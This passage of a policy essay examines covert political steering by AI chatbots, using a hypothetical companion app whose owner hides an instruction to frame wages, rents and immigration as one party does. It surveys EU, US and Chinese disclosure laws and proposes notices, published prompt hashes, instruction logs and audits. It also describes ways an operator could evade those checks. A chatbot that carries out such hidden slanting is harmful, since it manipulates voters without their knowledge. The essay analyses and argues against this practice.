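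In the British trial, participants who saw the full notice also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A campaign that discloses its intent therefore loses goodwill as well as persuasive power, and it could avoid both losses by hiding its intent, as long as no one found out.

Hiding persuasion also weakens it, at least in shopping, because a chatbot that must avoid suspicion cannot push as hard. When the researchers told the e-book chatbots to persuade subtly enough that nobody would notice, 41% of participants picked a sponsored book, compared with 55.5% when the chatbots promoted the books openly with labels.

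Users might also trust undisclosed chatbots more if they learned to expect a notice on every slanted one. Suppose ten steered chatbots have equally many users and each shifts opinions by 10 points. If six of them carry a required notice that halves their effect, the average shift falls to 7 points. The other four would have to shift their users by 17.5 points each to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely, but no one has measured how much the added trust would increase their effect. Each participant in these trials had only one conversation, so nobody could learn to treat a missing notice as a sign of neutrality.

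### Users who already know the persona

The chatbot trials all paired people with an unfamiliar chatbot and measured their opinions immediately afterwards, so they provide little evidence about someone who has talked with the same persona for a year. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that a notice may have less effect as users get used to it. Users who see a banner in every conversation about recipes and spreadsheets may no longer notice it when they ask about a ballot measure. They may also forget the notice sooner than they forget the chatbot's claims.

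Attachment to a persona could weaken or strengthen a user's reaction to disclosure. An attached user may excuse a persona that has helped them for months. In survey data from people who follow influencers on Facebook and Instagram, sponsorship notices seemed to do less harm when followers felt a strong parasocial relationship. But learning that a trusted persona has a political purpose could feel like a betrayal. The loyal followers who left in Kim and York's study may have felt betrayed.

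That survey evidence concerns products and human influencers, and it cannot show that closeness caused the milder reaction. The nearest evidence on disclosing AI identity comes from Anthis and colleagues. Some chatbots in their simulated conversations reminded the user that they were an AI, but the people who rated the conversations had only read them. No one has tested how people who are attached to a chatbot respond to notices about its operator, persuasive intent, political lean or instructions.

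Researchers could fill this gap with a small change to the eight-week trial of familiar and unfamiliar personas. Before the political conversations, they would show a notice of intent to a random half of each group. If the notice halved persuasion by the unfamiliar persona but barely affected the familiar one, that would mean attachment helps the operator keep its influence despite the notice. Detecting a 3-point difference between the notice's effects on the two personas' persuasion would take about 2,000 people in each of four groups, or 8,000 in total, because each effect is a difference between two groups. To find out whether the notice's effect wears off, the researchers would also need to show it to some people from the first day and to others only when politics came up.

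## What disclosure rules require, and what better ones would add

In the trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a notice that revealed a chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect, while a label that only identified it as an AI made no difference. As of December 2026, most laws that cover chatbots require only the label.

To see how the rules would treat engineered steering, suppose a companion app called Wren has three million users in Europe and the United States, all of whom know it is an AI. Its owner takes no money from any party or campaign. Before an election, the owner adds an instruction to the system prompt for Wren to describe wages, rents and immigration as one particular party does whenever they come up, and not to mention the instruction. Wren never tells anyone how to vote.

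### The European Union

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027 but left these transparency duties alone. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period was for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and it ended on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

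In guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) explains what the notice must contain. It has to tell people that they are dealing with something artificial, and it need not mention who wrote the instructions or why. One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough, but companions will probably need periodic reminders because users may become attached to them. A sentence in the terms and conditions does not count. (The Commission approved this text on 20 July 2026, but the guidelines apply only after formal adoption in all official languages, as the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states.)

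The guidelines place autocomplete tools outside Article 50(1), so the writing assistant that shifted people's views in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment might need no notice. However, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, must disclose both that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. If Wren emailed a landlord for a user, it would have to name the user. The guidelines do not require a companion to name its owner as the source of its political framing.

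Article 50(4) requires organisations to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about politics, unless a human has reviewed it or an editor takes responsibility for it. A private reply to one user is probably not "published", and the label would again reveal only that an AI wrote the text.

Article 5(1)(a) goes further and bans some systems outright. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the ban as covering "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort people's behaviour or aim to do so. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. A hidden instruction to favour one party could well count as deceptive. But the technique must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision and, as Wiggin's summary of the ban includes,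 cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A regulator would have to argue that a slightly different view of rent control harms a voter, or that many such changes together harm the electorate. The ban fits Wren much less well than it fits a companion that frightens a lonely user into staying at home on election day.

The postponed high-risk rules might eventually cover Wren. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those intended to influence an election or how people vote, if voters see the output directly. Companies that provide such systems must keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging, both of which would help an investigator. However, the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says in instructions, marketing and technical documents, and Wren's owner describes it as a friend to talk to. A regulator would have to find the hidden line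 before using it to dispute that description.

The EU's rules on political advertising are more promising. *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* covers any message "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum or voting behaviour, in any medium. Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. A linked notice must give the amount paid. According to the European Commission, the regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025.

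If a party paid Wren's owner for the slant, these duties would probably apply. But the regulation requires labels only for advertising *services*, which are normally paid for. Its definition of political advertising also includes "in-house activities", where an organisation spreads a political message on its own behalf, but according to the preamble these matter only for the chapter on targeting. Wren's owner works in-house, so users would see no label.

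The chapter on targeting restricts using personal data to choose who sees a political message, and generally requires explicit consent. If Wren gave café owners one slant and cashiers another, based on what it remembered about them, the chapter might apply even if nobody had paid. It would not apply if Wren gave every user the same slant. The owner could also argue that Wren's answers are editorial content or were never designed to influence votes. The regulation requires regulators to find evidence of design in the message and its context, and does not let them infer it only from the message's later effect.

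### The United States

American rules are scattered across states and agencies. Since July 2019, California's bot law, SB 1001, has prohibited using a bot to deceive people online in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It applies only if the operator intends to mislead people about whether the bot is human, and an operator who clearly discloses that it is a bot is not liable under the law. The AI accounts on Reddit hid what they were, although they weren't seeking votes. Wren's users already know that it is an AI.

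California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It defines a companion as a system that can meet a user's social needs, partly by "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025). It exempts customer service bots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists the main duties. Operators must tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, warn that it may not suit minors, and maintain procedures for conversations about suicide. They must also report each year how many users they referred to crisis services, but no comparable report covers political instructions.

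New York's companion law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires a notice whether or not anyone could be misled. Operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. Someone who talked with Wren all evening would see the notice twice but would not learn about the owner's instruction from it.

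The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsement guides, last revised in 2023, tell advertisers and endorsers to disclose any connection, such as a payment, that the audience would not expect and that might affect how it judges the endorsement. The current version also covers virtual influencers, which only appear to be people. The guides would apply if a manufacturer secretly paid for Wren to recommend its mattresses. But they concern the marketing of products and services, not political parties.

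The Federal Election Commission (FEC) requires campaigns to report their payments to influencers and to put a disclaimer on adverts they pay to place on someone else's website or app. No FEC rule expressly requires influencers to disclose those payments in ordinary posts. The creators in the 2024 experiment by Chmel and colleagues were paid to make videos about issues and endorsed no candidate, so neither agency's rules clearly required them to tell viewers about the payment. Wren's owner is further outside the rules, because nobody paid for the slant and Wren never openly advocates voting for a candidate.

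An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, describes engineered steering better than any other American text. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a language model's outputs unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The order therefore allows a slant if the developer discloses it. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies how to write the order's principles into their contracts and which documents to request from suppliers.

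But the order covers only models that federal agencies buy. Wren's owner has no federal contract and can ignore it. The order also gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma, which might lead officials to look harder for slants to the left than to the right.

### China

China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction, but exempt work assistants and services that answer factual questions (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The same political answer could therefore fall under different rules depending on whether it came from an AI companion or a search tool.

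Providers must tell users that they are not talking with a real person. If a user seems excessively dependent, the provider must display further reminders, including one after every two hours of continuous use. The rules also ban pleasing users so much that they become emotionally dependent, and manipulating their emotions to get them to make unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. The American companion laws contain no such general ban.

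These protections don't extend to political steering by the state, because the same article that bans manipulation also bans content that violates socialist core values. A Chinese version of Wren that favoured the ruling party's framing would be unlikely to be penalised, while one that favoured the party's critics would break the law. The highest fine is only about $30,000, or three cents per user for a companion with a million users, although the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

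### Where the gap lies

The table shows what Wren's users would learn under each rule and how the case would have to change for the rule to cover the slant itself. The row for China assumes that Wren operates there.

| Rule | Applies since | What Wren's users must learn | What would bring the slant within the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | That Wren is an AI, unless obvious | Nothing |
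| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | February 2025 | Nothing | Deception that impairs users' decisions and causes significant harm |
| EU advertising labels | October 2025 | Nothing | Payment by a party or other sponsor |
| EU limits on political targeting | October 2025 | Nothing | A slant tailored with personal data |
| California SB 1001 | July 2019 | Nothing | Passing Wren off as human to win votes |
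| California SB 243 | January 2026 | That Wren is an AI, if they could be misled | Nothing |
| New York companion law | November 2025 | That Wren is not human | Nothing |
| FTC endorsement guides | July 2023 (current version) | Nothing | Nothing, unless Wren also promotes a product |
| FEC internet disclaimers | March 2023 | Nothing | A campaign paying to place an advert in Wren |
| Federal order on AI purchases | July 2025 | Nothing | A federal contract |
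| Chinese companion rules | July 2026 | That Wren is an AI | Emotional manipulation, or content the state prohibits |

Most of these rules apply when someone mistakes a machine for a person or when someone is paid. Wren's owner has disclosed that Wren is a machine and has taken no money. The owner hides only an instruction, which most of these rules don't cover.

### What companies promise

Companies' own election policies address political steering more directly than most of these laws. OpenAI says on its 2026 election page, which NPR quotes, that it monitors bias to keep ChatGPT's responses "politically neutral". The West Virginia voter in NPR's report saw a version of this policy in practice when ChatGPT told him that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but could compare candidates against criteria he chose. In an earlier conversation, it had refused to discuss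 politics with him at all.

If Wren ran on an OpenAI model, its hidden line would appear to break the company's promise not to let people use its models for manipulation. OpenAI could check, since the system prompt would pass through its servers with every request. Wren's owner could avoid this check by running a freely available model on a private server.

A company can also rewrite its policy whenever it likes, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it follows the current one. Public promises create some legal risk because the FTC can act against businesses that mislead consumers about their products. If Wren's owner advertised it as politically neutral, the hidden instruction might make that advertisement deceptive. An owner who promised nothing would face less of this risk, which gives companies a reason to keep quiet about politics.

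### The free-speech objection

A newspaper owner can tell editors to favour a party without telling readers, and Wren's owner could reasonably ask why a chatbot should be different. American courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's companion chatbots was speech, in an early ruling in a case against the company. But courts may well protect the owner's instruction, because it expresses a person's political choice.

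The best reply is that newspaper readers all see the same front page, so rivals can quote and answer it, while Wren's users each read a private conversation, and nobody outside the company can see the pattern. This argument supports requiring disclosure, but not a ban on slanted chatbots. American courts have also generally been more willing to uphold requirements to state facts than bans on political speech. How well the reply works depends on what each proposal would make the operator reveal.

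### Naming the operator and the funder

Wren's users would learn almost nothing from a rule requiring every chatbot to disclose who runs it and who pays for its political content, because they already know the company's name and there is no funder. The rule would help more where a campaign's contractor runs a slanted chatbot as a "neutral guide", or where a lobby group secretly pays a companion app to talk about wages.

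A funder could evade the rule by paying through an organisation with a bland name. The EU's advertising regulation tries to prevent this by requiring the name of whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, and by applying its duties to the real provider if a contract exists only to avoid them. But a rich supporter who bought the app would have no payment to disclose.

Deciding which content is political can take far more work than writing a name on a label. Google and Meta stopped carrying political adverts in the EU because they considered the regulation too burdensome or unclear. Chatbot companies might similarly refuse political questions, and voters would then lose balanced answers as well as slanted ones.

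Opponents of naming funders argue that anonymity protects unpopular speakers. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in the case of a woman who had handed out her own. But in *Citizens United* (2010), which freed companies to spend money on elections, eight of the nine justices voted to uphold the requirement to say who was behind an advert. A chatbot with millions of users is more like a large advertiser than a person handing out leaflets.

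### A notice inside the conversation

A more useful rule would turn the steering into open persuasion by requiring disclosure of the instruction itself. An operator that told a chatbot to favour a party, a candidate or one side of a ballot measure would have to say so in the conversation when the subject came up. Wren might then display the message "The company that runs Wren has told it to describe wages as Party A does."

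The notice would appear only in political conversations. Zu's figure of 3.9% suggests that most users would rarely see it, so they should be less likely to start ignoring it, a problem the European Commission's guidelines call "banner blindness". An honest operator would mainly lose influence and goodwill.

A dishonest operator would leave the notice out, so the rule needs a way to discover hidden instructions, and it must cover training and search settings as well as prompts. It must also define carefully which instructions favour one side. Anthropic tells Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth, which is also an instruction about politics. If the rule required a notice for it, users would see the same notice on balanced chatbots as on slanted ones.

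Courts are wary of laws that force speakers to give opinions about their own speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A law that made operators announce "this chatbot is biased" would have a similar weakness, because people disagree about what bias is. Requiring operators to quote an instruction they wrote would be easier to defend, because they can do so accurately without conceding that the chatbot's answers are unfair.

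### Publishing system prompts and their changes

If operators published every version of their system prompts with dates, journalists could notice a new line about immigration the week before an election. Researchers could also run the prompt with and without that line, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with Grok's. Few ordinary users would read the prompts, so most would benefit only if someone else reported the change.

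Wren's owner could comply and still steer users by moving the slant into training data, search sources or the rules for using memory. The owner could also publish one prompt and run another. A *cryptographic hash* would make this riskier. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one comma produces a different code. If operators had to publish the hash of each prompt on the day they introduced it, an investigator who later obtained the prompt could check whether it matched. This would expose any later changes to the text, but it would not prove that the company had used that prompt for every user.

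Hashes would also make disclosure less risky. Full prompts can contain trade secrets and safety instructions, and publishing these helps competitors and people who want to get around the safeguards. An operator could publish the passages about politics in full and only a hash of the rest.

Wren's owner might compare compulsory publication to making a newspaper print its editor's notes to reporters. The comparison has some force in the United States, where the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression. Governments can largely avoid the problem by making publication a condition of selling to them. The 2025 federal order already lets suppliers show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. That condition would not cover Wren or any other consumer app with no government customers.

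### Logging political instructions

A company could instead keep a log of its political instructions, with the names of whoever requested and approved them, and show it only to a regulator or court. Of the six proposals, this would reveal the most about intent.

Storing the text would cost almost nothing. A prompt of about 900 words takes up around 5 kilobytes, so even if an operator rewrote it every day, a year's versions would fit into 2 megabytes. Recording changes to training data and grading rules would take more work, because these may involve many people and thousands of small decisions, and somebody would have to decide which of them were political.

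Wren's owner could give an engineer the instruction verbally and have it logged as "tone improvements". A log still makes concealment harder, because the engineer must either falsify a record or refuse, and it gives a whistleblower evidence to cite. An operator abroad might not keep a log.

In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to let Maryland enforce a law that made newspapers and other websites publish details of their political adverts and keep records for state inspection. Officials who could read a company's political instructions at will might also use them against its owner. But the Supreme Court held in *Herbert v. Lando* (1979) that journalists had no absolute right to keep their editorial decisions secret from someone suing them for libel. A log of political instructions that stayed with the company until a court ordered its release would be closer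 to *Herbert* than to Maryland's law.

### Outside audits

An audit can expose a slant that the operator denies, which none of the disclosure duties above can do alone, but it cannot show whether the slant was deliberate. Wren's owner might evade an audit by slanting answers for only a few users.

Testing every chatbot throughout a campaign would be expensive, so a law could exempt services below a size threshold. China's companion rules, for example, require a safety assessment when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

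Official audits raise the most serious free-speech problem of these proposals, because a government would be judging the politics of a service that might criticise it. The auditors could be independent organisations with different politics, and the law could require them to publish their results but set no penalty for a slant.

Much of this could happen without forcing anyone to disclose anything. Companies' terms of service often forbid automated testing, so a researcher who tests a chatbot thoroughly may lose access or face a lawsuit. A law protecting good-faith audits would remove that risk and let more people publish what they find.

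### Access for researchers

Researchers with access to real conversations might find that Wren gives its new framing only to users who say they are undecided. The EU's existing access scheme for vetted researchers probably does not cover Wren, which has three million users, far below the threshold of 45 million in the EU. Some companions also run entirely on the user's device, so there is no central record to study.

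The main drawback is the risk to privacy. People tell companion chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts, and removing names does not always hide who is speaking. Users might also talk less freely about politics if they thought strangers could read the conversation. This free-speech objection on behalf of users is stronger than the operator's complaint about having to help its critics.

Researchers can answer much of it by asking for volunteers, or by working without seeing the conversations. For example, they could send the operator a program that counts how often answers about wages begin with job losses and returns only weekly totals. A regulator would need to supervise the process, because the operator could alter the program or the data. If the weekly totals jumped just after Wren's owner added the line, a court would have good reason to order the log's release.
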